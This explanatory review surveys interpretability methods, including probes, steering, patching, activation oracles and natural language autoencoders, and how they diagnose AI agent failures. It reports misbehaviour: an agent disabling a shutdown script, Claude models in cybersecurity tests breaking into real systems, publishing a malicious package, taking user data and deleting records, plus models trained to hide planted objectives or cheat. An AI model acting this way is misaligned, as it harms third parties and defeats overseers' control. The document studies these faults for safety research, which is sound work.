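A script can catch this failure by comparing each action with the list, but it can't show why the model chose something that wasn't on it. The same check counts copying errors, such as a missing bracket, so the 32.6% may include different kinds of faults. Aghzal and colleagues say that the most common invented actions involved elements such as "Search", "Explore" or "Find", which would make sense on a different page.

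### Reading the next word early

A language model's last step turns its final activation into a score for every token it could write next. The logit lens applies that step to activations from earlier layers, which gives a rough early estimate of the model's next token.

Aghzal and colleagues used the lens just before the model wrote the name of a page element. Layers 21 to 27 (the last seven of 28, counting from 0) converged on words such as "Search", "Enter" and "Find" in invented actions, and on the correct words for the page in valid ones. At layer 24, the top word in invented actions was often 搜索, Chinese for "search", before the English word replaced it.

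The model was probably representing the general idea of searching, because just miscopying an English entry wouldn't explain the Chinese word. The agreement in the last layers is less informative, because the lens at layer 27 nearly reproduces the model's real output. The lens also can't show why the model chose to search.

### A warning before the first word

The researchers then trained linear probes to predict whether an action would be invented. They read the activations at three points: the end of the prompt, the start of the selector (the code that identifies a page element) and the start of the descriptive text inside the selector. They trained the probes on 1,433 actions and tested them on 356 from other episodes.

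The layer-18 probe had an AUC of 0.80, where 0.5 is chance, at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Probes at the two later points did better, even at layer 0. By then the model had written its sentence of reasoning and a word such as "TYPE" or "CLICK", so these probes may have relied mostly on that text.

Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the model has already committed to an invented action before it starts writing. But the probe may only be detecting pages that make invention more likely. Activations at the end of the prompt depend only on the prompt, so if the same prompt sometimes leads the model to invent an element and sometimes doesn't, this probe can't predict which will happen. Rerunning each step several times would show how often the same prompt leads to an invented element.

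*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows that differences in task difficulty can make a predictor look accurate even when it can't tell which attempts at a given task will fail. In its example, a coding agent solves one task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that gives every attempt its task's failure rate has an AUC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts, but 0.50 within each task. On full benchmarks, predictors that used no information from the current run reached up to 0.945. Early in a run, monitors typically scored only 0.50 to 0.55 when comparing attempts at the same task, and probes on activations were also weak.

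The same caution applies to *Doomed from the Start* (2026), which reports an AUC of 0.86 for predicting failure after the first round of a crafting game. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) adds that the length of a model's reasoning and the form of its answer can also predict errors, so a probe can score well without detecting the fault.

*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) provides some evidence that a model can commit to a decision before it writes its reasoning. The researchers used a model's activations to predict, before it had written any reasoning, whether it would call a tool. When they steered the model to the opposite decision, its reasoning often justified the new choice. If the CarMax agent works the same way, it may have chosen the search box before it wrote its sentence of reasoning, so that sentence may not explain the choice.

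### Steering the agent back to the list

To test whether the probe's direction affects the action, Aghzal and colleagues pushed the activations towards the "valid" side. These are the results for three of the probes at the same steering strength:

| Where they steered | Invented actions fixed | Valid actions broken |
|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt, layer 18 | 41.5% | 10.8% |
| Start of the selector, layer 17 | 85.4% | 7.0% |
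| Start of the text inside it, layer 18 | 46.3% | 19.4% |

At the best strength, steering every action would reduce the error rate from 32.6% to about 9.5%. Out of 1,000 actions, 326 would be invented and 674 valid, and steering would fix about 278 of the invented ones and break about 47 of the valid ones. However, the published percentages are consistent with a test on only 41 invented actions, so the true fix rate could differ considerably from 85%. Doubling the strength fixed none of the invented actions and broke 96.9% of the valid ones.

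The early warning and the best repair also come from different probes. The direction that predicted errors before the model produced any output fixed fewer than half of them. The 85% figure comes from a probe applied later, after the model had written its reasoning and chosen a type of action.

Steering shows that the direction influences the action, but it doesn't identify the fault. The model might invent search boxes because it strongly expects every shopping site to have one, or because the list is so long that little of it influences the choice. Steering the model towards copying from the list could fix the action in either case. A developer would still need to know which fault was present, because a shorter list might help with the second but not the first.

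The test also counts any action on the list as "fixed", even if it doesn't help the user. The steered agent would pass by clicking a link to CarMax's privacy policy when the user is looking for a Tesla.

### A different list format

The original prompts listed the actions in JSON, a data format full of brackets and quotation marks. Aghzal and colleagues repeated the tasks with a numbered list that contained the same selectors. With the list, the same steering direction fixed 58.1% of invented actions, down from 85.4%, and still broke 7.0% of valid ones. The probes also became much less accurate.

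This can happen because a probe learns anything that separates the two groups in its training data. In an invented example, two numbers in the activation matter in the JSON prompts. The first reflects how strongly the model tends towards an imagined search box, and the second reflects JSON punctuation that tends to lead to one. The probe gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.8, so moving the activation by 40 along the probe's direction changes the first number by 24 and the second by 32. When the prompt uses a numbered list instead, changing the first number still helps, but changing the second may do nothing.

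The direction still fixed more than half of the errors, so it must reflect something besides the format. The new prompt also changed slightly more than the format, because it had the model answer in the list format and told it to copy selectors "character for character". Even so, a developer who used this direction as a safeguard would have to test it again after every change to the prompt.

### Looking for the responsible parts

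If the fault lies in a few parts of the network, changing those parts should repair it. Earlier researchers studying models that ignored documents in the prompt found that feed-forward layers (another name for MLPs) could outweigh what attention heads had copied from the documents. They reduced the errors by weakening the feed-forward layers and strengthening the heads.

Aghzal and colleagues first tested the parts one at a time on valid actions, multiplying each feed-forward layer's output by ten and adding random noise to each head. Most of these changes had little effect. When a change did break an action, the result was usually garbled. For example, amplifying layer 15 turned a valid selector into a string beginning "VA R-1000000000", which does not resemble a plausible search box. They take this as evidence that no single part is responsible. But multiplying a layer's output by ten is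 a crude change that might produce nonsense even if that layer contributed to the natural error.

They then tried dozens of combinations. The best one tripled the output of every head in layer 22 and halved the feed-forward outputs in layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9% of invented actions and broke 2.4% of valid ones, or about 29 repairs and 16 new errors per 1,000 actions. The contrast with steering suggests that the relevant information is spread across many parts, although the researchers could have missed a small group of parts that work together.

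### Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching can help find the part of the input that matters, as well as where the network carries the information. Aghzal and colleagues applied it to cases where the model began the name of an invented element with "Search":

1. Run the model normally and save its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to one part of the input, such as the action list. If "Search" becomes less likely, the model was using something in that part.
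3. Repeat the noisy run, but copy back the saved activation at one layer and one token.
4. Measure how much of the lost probability returns. Repeat this for other layers and tokens to find where restoring the activation helps most.

They also restored the outputs of attention and of the feed-forward layers separately.

| Input with noise | Probability of "Search" | Best recovery, whole activation | Best recovery, attention only | Best recovery, feed-forward only |
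|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the selector | 0.682 | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Task description | 0.672 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Action list | 0.325 | 0.360 | 0.075 | 0.067 |

The action list clearly matters, because noise there roughly halved the probability of "Search" compared with noise elsewhere. So the model used something in the list and still chose an element that wasn't in it. The task description seems to matter surprisingly little, but the model had already written its sentence of reasoning, which may have supplied the same information.

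The recovery of 0.36 is less informative than it looks because it came from restoring the whole activation at the last layer, at the position where the model was about to write the word. Restoring this activation almost guarantees the original output, whatever caused it. Restoring only the attention or feed-forward outputs recovered much less, which is consistent with a computation spread over several parts of the model.

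The list could matter because of its length, the wording of one entry or the lack of anything like a search box, and this result doesn't show which. The important input also varied between steps. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same element before, so the model could still recover it from its history when the researchers added noise to the list.

### Too little from the sparse autoencoder

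Aghzal and colleagues also tried a ready-made sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features, looking for the ten whose activity differed most between invented and valid actions. Most of these features promoted words unrelated to the error. The researchers suggest that an autoencoder trained on ordinary text may lack features for things an agent does, such as keeping track of a goal.

That explanation is plausible, but this was a narrow test. They applied one autoencoder to layer 27, which they chose because patching had recovered the most there. Layer 27 is the last layer, so patching it was likely to recover a lot whatever the cause. Steering worked best at layers 17 and 18, so those would be more promising to examine. An autoencoder trained on agent traces would test their explanation more directly.

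### A local cause and a fixed baseline

Aghzal and colleagues argue that these difficulties arise because standard interpretability methods rest on the assumptions that a small set of components and input positions causes the behaviour, and that researchers can compare two runs that differ in one controlled way.

Both assumptions hold fairly well for a simple question such as where the Eiffel Tower is. Changing "Eiffel Tower" to "Colosseum" changes the answer from Paris to Rome, and researchers can copy activations between the two runs to find which ones account for the different answers. But two steps from a web agent may involve different tasks, pages and histories, so copying activations from one to the other would change many things at once.

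To create more closely matched pairs of runs, Aghzal and colleagues removed the valid action the agent had chosen and ran the step again. The model invented an action in only 38% of cases and, according to their summary of the work, picked another valid action in the other 62%. The paired runs then diverged quickly. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in only 28.1% of the pairs, and the two pages had a word-overlap score of 0.52, where 1 means they contain the same words.

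This makes long runs hard to compare, but it is less of a problem when explaining a single step. At the step where the action was removed, the two prompts differed by only one entry, so the 38% of pairs that ended in an invented action could have been a good starting point for patching. These cases may not be typical, and removing an entry shifts the tokens after it, but the comparison would be much cleaner than one between different websites.

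The evidence against a local cause also comes from single steps. No task had more than ten steps, and none of the component tests tracked a mistaken belief from one step to the next. The results show how hard it is to explain one choice from a long, messy prompt. It seems likely that faults that build up over many steps are even harder to explain, but the results don't directly test this larger claim. The website can also change, according to an earlier version of the study, so the same computation may succeed one day and fail the next.

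The researchers acknowledge that they tested one model on one kind of task with some of the available methods, but the failure also occurs elsewhere. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) found that 34% of actions from OpenAI's GPT-5 nano were invalid when it had to write out the action and its target. The figure fell to 2% when it only had to pick a number from a list of valid actions. This repair is simpler than steering and doesn't require explaining the model's computation. But the model then often made arbitrary choices, so the change may have hidden the fault. Aghzal, Stein and Yao recommend letting agents report uncertainty instead of forcing them to act at every step.

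In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found evidence of a local cause for how models choose between tools such as a calendar and a weather service. They copied the outputs of individual heads and layers between requests and identified components that carry the choice in two models with 4 billion parameters. Most of their requests had a single turn and a fixed list of tools, so their prompts were much tidier than a live web page. The result suggests that a model's size alone doesn't prevent researchers from finding a local cause, but it can't show whether the same method would work on the CarMax agent.

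### Does a probe read the choice or the request?

Wu and colleagues also ran controls that are useful for judging other probes. They averaged a model's activations over a few requests for each tool, then steered the model by adding the difference between two tools' averages. In eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, this switched the call to the tool they were steering toward in 56–78% of test pairs. At the last layer, steering only raised the score of the tool's name. In the middle layers of the three models they examined closely, steering this way switched more calls than a direction built only to raise that score, so it affected more than the final choice of word.

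The evidence that the model's choice of tool could be read from its activations was less convincing. A separate text encoder that saw only the request identified the right tool about as well as the activations did. To separate the model's choice from the meaning of the request, Wu and colleagues shuffled the list of tools and examined the cases where the model's answer changed. In one model, the activations matched the answer for the order it was given 172 times and the answer for the other order 75 times. In a second model, both counts were 76, and the third model failed the test the researchers had set in advance.

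This affects how to interpret *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026). Tatsat and Shater trained probes on sparse-autoencoder features from two models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, to predict whether an agent needs a tool and how risky its next tool call is. The tool-need probe was right 75.3% and 71.4% of the time, respectively, compared with 81.8% and 81.0% for probes on the raw activations. They prefer the features despite the lower accuracy because a person can inspect them.

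In one test, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool in 34.2% of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged about 75% of these omissions. In the main test, the probe detected about 74% of all the steps that needed a tool, so it seems to work about as well when the model skips the call as it does overall. It is therefore probably detecting the need for a tool from the request, not from the model's decision. Its top features responded to numbers and formal language, which fits this interpretation. The flagged omissions may therefore not show that the model recognised the need for a tool but didn't act on it.

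Tatsat and Shater also removed the ten most important features and found that 4 of the probe's 10 predictions for GPT-OSS flipped. They point out that this test shows which features their monitor relies on, but not whether those features control the model. By contrast, *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) reports an intervention on the models themselves, which moved the rate of tool calls from near 0% to near 100% in five models.

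A simpler check is to run the model more than once on the same request and compare the answers. In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on last-layer activations to detect wrong tool calls. The classifiers were 73–86% accurate across three models, while comparing three answers was 94–95% accurate. However, comparing answers takes more computation, and for one model it caught only 45% of the errors, while the classifier caught 74%.

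### Labelling each step as a success or failure

Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, tried to find when an agent's run starts to go wrong. They studied Llama-2-7B in two text-based worlds, one for science experiments and one for household tasks. They let the agent continue several times from each step and averaged the final rewards. A step that usually leads to success gets a high average reward, even if the original run later failed.

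They turned these rewards into labels with conformal prediction, which compares a new case with a set of known ones. Suppose only 4 of 99 known successful steps have a reward as low as the new step's. The new step's score for success is then (4 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.05. This is below a threshold of 0.1, so the step's reward looks too low for a success. If the step also fits the known failures, they label it a failure. If new steps resemble the known ones, this rule mislabels at most 10% of successful steps as failures.

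Probes trained on these labels were 73–100% accurate on most tests in the science world and 60–95% on most in the household world. Scores such as 83% and 92% suggest that some of the science tests had only about a dozen cases. The labelling rule also leaves out steps that fit both groups or neither, which removes many of the hardest cases. Because the steps being compared come from different tasks, a probe could again score well by recognising difficult tasks.

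The steering results give little reason to think that these probes had found the fault. Steering towards success at the third step raised accuracy by 1.1%, compared with 2.8% for generating several answers and keeping the best, and 6.8% for one form of further training. Kaur and colleagues call their result competitive because steering takes less computation, and describe it as preliminary. They steered only slightly and at a single step, so a better-designed intervention might raise accuracy further.

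None of these researchers had an independent record of what caused each natural error. Aghzal and colleagues want agent benchmarks that record each failure and what triggered it, so that researchers can check an explanation against a known cause.

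## Models with planted faults: how often do the techniques find a known cause?

Researchers rarely know the true cause of a natural failure, so they sometimes plant a fault, as with the hint pixels for the Atari agents. With language models, they train in an unwanted behaviour, give the model to investigators who don't know what the behaviour is, and count how often the investigators find it. Researchers also need to check that the planted behaviour really appears, because training can teach something other than what they intended. The maze agent, for example, learned to head for the corner when its training rewarded it for reaching the cheese.

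### A model trained to please its graders

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) planted an objective in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Language models often learn partly from a reward model, a second network that scores their answers. The planted objective was to exploit errors in those scores. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe two stages of training:

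1. The model read a body of text that included invented documents about a fake University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed preferences of reward models, such as liking recipes with chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor.
2. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

An investigator who notices that the model puts chocolate in every recipe has found only a symptom. The cause is that the model does whatever it has learned reward models favour, which also explains dozens of its other odd habits.

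Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three could examine the model's internals and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model, and failed. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the interpretability tools that worked in Anthropic's earlier experiments did so by helping investigators trace the odd behaviour to the training data.

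A later version of the game, with AI agents as the investigators, supports this. The agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but not with one whose training data left out the fake study. The autoencoder may have mainly helped the agents search for incriminating documents. That would be little help to a developer whose agent runs on another company's model, since the developer usually can't see the training data.

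### Fifty-six models and an AI investigator

Testing tools on one model can't show which work in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattering users, hard-coding the answers to programming tests and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour using either 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it or 40,000 documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods, which gave four models per behaviour and 56 in total. All 56 showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original model did.

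The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then submitted ten guesses. Another language model judged whether any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 investigations for each combination of model and tool.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
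| Writing the user's next message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from an automated auditor, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion makes the model continue plain text outside the chat format, and prefilling makes it begin its answer with chosen words. These techniques didn't help when the investigator had to write the prompts itself, but they did when another model wrote a varied set of prompts, ran them all and returned the results.

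Allowing ten guesses makes success easier, since a list of common faults would sometimes include flattery by luck. The differences between tools are therefore more informative than the success rates themselves, but they also depend on how the researchers planted the fault. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had only seen examples of not confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had also been penalised for confessing in later training. Tools that use the model's internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group but lowered it by 3.8 percentage points on the hardest.

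### Evidence that the investigator didn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could reveal good evidence without helping the investigator, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never used it. With prefilling, the investigator often made the model begin with words it would probably have written anyway.

Some tools distracted the investigators. Those who read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those without them, and half of those who read the summaries used their questions to follow up ideas from them. Steering models towards honesty made them report faults they didn't have, so the investigator followed false leads.

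The investigator could also see the right evidence and not understand what it meant. For the model that hard-coded test answers, a sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code. People had the same trouble with the Tug of War agent's search trees.

A tool can still make a large difference in a particular case. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In its easiest version, the investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. It found this in 15 runs when prefilling with generated prompts, so access to the model's internals wasn't necessary. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as investigators become more capable, and Haiku 4.5 is a small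 model by current standards.

### Asking questions about activations

Activation oracles, like the one Anthropic used on the model that kept writing 48, can answer specific questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to study. They give it a question with placeholder tokens, and add one of the studied model's activations, v, to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

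h' = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h. If h has length 10 and v has length 50, they add a fifth of v, which also has length 10, so that neither dominates the sum.

The researchers train the oracle on about a million examples whose correct answers they already know. In each example, the oracle answers a question about a model's hidden instructions, classifies a text, or predicts the words just before or after the activations. None of the examples include activations from models with planted faults.

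Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracle on models trained to give clues to a secret word without saying it. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that secretly followed coded instructions, it scored 59% against 52%. In two of three tests of this kind, it matched or beat the best method that used only prompts and outputs. It was often wrong, and it gave answers even when its confidence was low because it hadn't been trained to express doubt.

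Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, found more serious problems. In one test, nearly half of the oracle's 77 answers were vague or generic. When they asked it to predict the answers to arithmetic problems, it gave "10" and "12" for every problem, including one whose answer was −8,369.

The researchers also tested whether the oracle was reading the model's state or just recovering nearby text. Some problems gave the length and width of a swimming pool, while others gave only its area. They took phrases that could appear in the working for either version, such as "That means we only need to", and collected each phrase's activations in both contexts. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases, and never correctly identified the missing information.

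Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, think some of the poor results come from how researchers scored the answers. Oracles built on Qwen models tend to answer "No" to everything. In a test for answers biased towards the user's opinion, one oracle had an accuracy of only 50%, but comparing its scores for "Yes" and "No" gave an AUC of 0.83. However, Jakkli and colleagues reported an AUC of only 0.60 on their version of this test, so the tendency to say "No" can't explain that result.

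Bauer and colleagues also reduced confabulation by sampling ten answers to each question and accepting an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. On secret words, this raised precision from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of questions got an answer. Agreement doesn't help when the oracle makes the same mistake every time, as it may have done with "10" and "12".

### Describing an activation well enough to rebuild it

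An oracle's question can suggest an answer. If someone asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle may say yes because it sounds plausible. Natural language autoencoders avoid this by producing a description without a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor turns the paragraphs back into an activation ĥ. The training signal is the error ‖h − ĥ‖², and the verbaliser earns more reward when this is small. They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

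FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect copy scores 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 1.0 and the autoencoder's error is 0.3, its score is 0.7.

Without preparation, the verbaliser produces nonsense, so the researchers first train both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was told to imagine what a model reading the text must be "thinking about". The descriptions therefore start out as another model's guesses. This first training gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

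Anthropic tested the autoencoder on the model from Marks and colleagues' game, this time using an AI investigator without access to the training data. Anthropic reports that the investigator found the hidden objective in 12% to 15% of attempts with the autoencoder and in less than 3% without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. The improvement is large, but the investigator still failed in at least 85% of attempts with the autoencoder.

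The source of the successful descriptions is also uncertain, because the verbaliser began as a copy of the faulty model and its weights contained knowledge of the fake study. When it described a chocolate recipe as a case of "known reward model biases", it may have drawn on that knowledge as well as the activation. The clue would help the investigator either way, but would be weaker evidence of what produced that recipe if it came partly from the weights. The grading rules also accepted such descriptions as evidence for the objective. Descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a later layer included some of the odd habits but not reward models, so an investigator who picked the wrong layer could have missed the cause.

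### Why a good copy can come from a false description

The reward depends on how well the whole description lets the reconstructor copy the activation, not on whether each sentence is true. In an invented example, an activation is (0.8, 0.6), where the first number reflects Korean history and the second reflects formal writing. From the description "a formal text about history", the reconstructor produces (0.5, 0.6), a squared error of 0.09. Adding "it cites the annals of the Joseon dynasty" changes the result to (0.8, 0.6) and reduces the error to 0. The text never cites those annals, but the false sentence improves the copy because it points to Korea. Another false sentence might not affect the reconstruction, in which case the reward wouldn't be lower for including it.

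Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted one claim at a time from real descriptions and measured the change in the error. Deleting true claims raised the error more on average than deleting false ones, and deleting false but related claims raised it more than deleting unrelated ones. The results were too noisy to check a single claim this way. The share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while the copies improved, so a better copy doesn't imply a more truthful description.

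The two networks could in principle also develop a private code, but there is little sign that they did. The reconstructor's score fell only slightly when the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The researchers advise trusting general themes over details, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens over those that appear once. They can check these rules only for claims about the text. For example, one description invented a white jacket, which can be caught by checking the text, but there is no similar way to check a claim that the model "suspects a test".

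### A list of words the model is ready to use

The Jacobian lens, which turned up unwritten words such as "punish" in the Prisoner's Dilemma games, doesn't produce sentences at all. Nor does it need a training signal. In the original method, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), researchers calculate how a tiny change to an activation in a middle layer would change the final layer, at the same token and at all later ones. They average this over 1,000 prompts to get one matrix J for each layer. The lens is then

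word scores = softmax(W × norm(Jh))

where norm rescales the result, W is the model's usual step from final activations to word scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens is the same calculation without J, so it treats a middle layer as if it used the same code as the last one. Averaging over many prompts is meant to pick out concepts the model could put into words in general, not just in the current sentence.

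In Marks and colleagues' model, "reward" and "bias" regularly appeared among the lens's top 25 words at the start of an answer, even when the user asked for a banana bread recipe. They never appeared in a control model, and the logit lens didn't find them in the faulty one. But the researchers already knew the objective and counted those two words. Many other words on the list were ordinary, such as "chat" and "assistant", so an investigator who didn't know the objective might have overlooked "reward" and "bias". The result isn't comparable with the autoencoder's 12% to 15%.

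A test on a second model shows how easy it is to read too much into a word. That model had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and when researchers made it begin an answer with "I", the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "trick". But these words were already common once the model had read documents about cheating, before the coding training in which it learned to cheat, so they may have reflected what it had read rather than an intention to cheat in that answer. In another case, Claude replaced a tool's wrong result with the correct one, and "hiding" appeared before the tool had replied. The researchers attribute the word to the prompt, which described tool calls as private.

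Interventions give better evidence. In a simulated test of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would resort to blackmail, the researchers removed the lens directions for words such as "fictional" and "scenario". The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and the number in which it attempted blackmail rose from none to 13 of 180. This shows that those directions influenced its behaviour.

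Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens, in October 2026. In the earlier version, very noisy measurements from some tokens spoiled the average. The new version groups similar activations, computes a separate matrix for each group and combines the matrices with learned weights, which mostly discard the bad groups. It also filters out spurious words. Anthropic reports that the new lens finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. A cleaner list of words should reduce false leads, but an investigator still has to work out why a word is on it.

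### The case for trying simple methods first

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Its post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, says the results had been disappointing and that most existing techniques struggle with large models, agents and long reasoning. The team now picks a task with a measurable result and tries the simplest methods first, such as reading the written reasoning, changing the prompt, probing and steering. It turns to complicated methods only if these fail.

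One of its examples is an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro that had to solve a series of mathematics problems. When the agent learned that it would be shut down before it could finish, it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. This looked like self-preservation, but the agent's written reasoning suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. After the team stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the agent always complied. This result supports the diagnosis much more strongly than the reasoning alone does. It doesn't completely rule out a weak tendency to avoid shutdown, since a firmer instruction might have overridden that too.

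The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It still considers them useful for finding things nobody thought to look for, but says a purpose-built dataset works better once researchers know what they want to study. Later planted-fault tests mostly support this advice. The best tools in *AuditBench* needed only prompts and outputs. In Marks and colleagues' game, investigators who had only the early training data could find the fake study almost immediately by searching for "reward model". The natural language autoencoder gave them no further advantage.

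Simple methods aren't always enough, however. The autoencoder did help when investigators had no training data. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a game in which investigators who could only prompt the models and read their outputs couldn't identify those that deliberately underperformed.

In replies to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic argued that great discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their work. Another commenter answered that most progress comes from smaller steps. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity but thinks too many already do. Scores on planted faults can't settle this disagreement about how to divide research effort.

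*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to keeping interpretability's tools while judging them by a downstream measure. *AuditBench* shows why this could matter. One of its models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When the investigator had the model write users' messages, it wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, much like those in its training conversations. This exposed the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model. That is a success if the aim is to find the behaviour, but the tool worked by leaking training examples and didn't show how the model decides what feedback to give.

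### Planted faults and natural ones

A fault may be easier to find if it reveals its training examples. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that planting a fault through narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, whereas a natural fault may be spread more widely. Karvonen and colleagues mixed ordinary conversations into the training of some of their models to reduce this problem, but they still describe their tests as simplified and narrow. The DeepMind team praises Marks and colleagues' game but warns that specially built models can have quirks that don't generalise.

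Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones, because the researchers trained these models to conceal their behaviour. An agent that always books the flight in the top row hasn't been trained to hide the habit, and shuffling the rows exposes it.

Some natural faults resemble planted ones. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one case, the autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began, and even before the user's mention of vodka. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples. Like the wrong label behind the repeated 48, these were specific errors in the training data, and finding them independently confirmed the diagnosis. The web agent's imaginary search boxes may instead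 come from a general expectation built up over thousands of shopping sites, in which case there may be no faulty examples to find.

These games are also about what a model tends to do, or why it has a set of habits. An investigator can win by reporting that a model flatters its users, without explaining why it gave any particular answer. Someone with a failed agent run usually needs to know why the agent made one particular decision, and a model with a planted habit has no known correct explanation for a single decision.

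## Claude models that attacked real systems during tests: a diagnosis that had to be revised

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found that three of its models had broken into real computer systems. Each test asked a model to retrieve a secret piece of text, called a flag, from a machine in a fictional scenario. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking, because Anthropic wanted to measure their full abilities.

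Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry that most Python software comes from. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system after its assigned target shut down. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional company in its test, downloaded its users' data and deleted records.

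Nobody had planted a fault in these models, so Anthropic had no known answer to check its diagnosis against. But it could rerun the models from any point, read their activations and search their training data. It needed to explain particular decisions as well as general tendencies.

### Why the first explanation didn't last

Anthropic published the first explanation on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It considered the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment, in which the models themselves would not have acted as their developers intended. It said the models had believed, arguably reasonably, that the real systems were part of the simulation.

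The same post contained a reason to doubt this. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that it must be in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was correct. It never reversed that decision.

A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic named two faults in the models. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had not yet worked out whether the models had knowingly ignored signs that their targets were real.

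On 9 September, Anthropic used *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) to withdraw its July explanation, admitting that it had made strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The right fix depends on why Mythos 5 continued. Closing the internet connection and writing a clearer prompt might be enough if it made an honest mistake, but the model needs fixing too if it would have found a reason to continue anyway.

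### What fresh copies made of the same evidence

Anthropic took the tool outputs that Mythos 5 had received during its run and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the model, without the earlier conversation. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model's written reasoning treated the outputs as simulated 72% of the time and ignored the issue 27% of the time. It clearly called them real in only three cases, or about 1%. (Three cases would be 1% of roughly 270 outputs, so the comparison can't cover all 1,881 actions in the run.)

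So the model could recognise the evidence, but didn't do so during the task. But some of the gap is reasonable. The original model had read a prompt stating that there was no internet access, which the fresh copies hadn't, and a pilot who knows he is in a flight simulator is right to treat a fire alarm as part of the exercise. The copies were also asked directly whether each output was real, a question the original model had no need to address.

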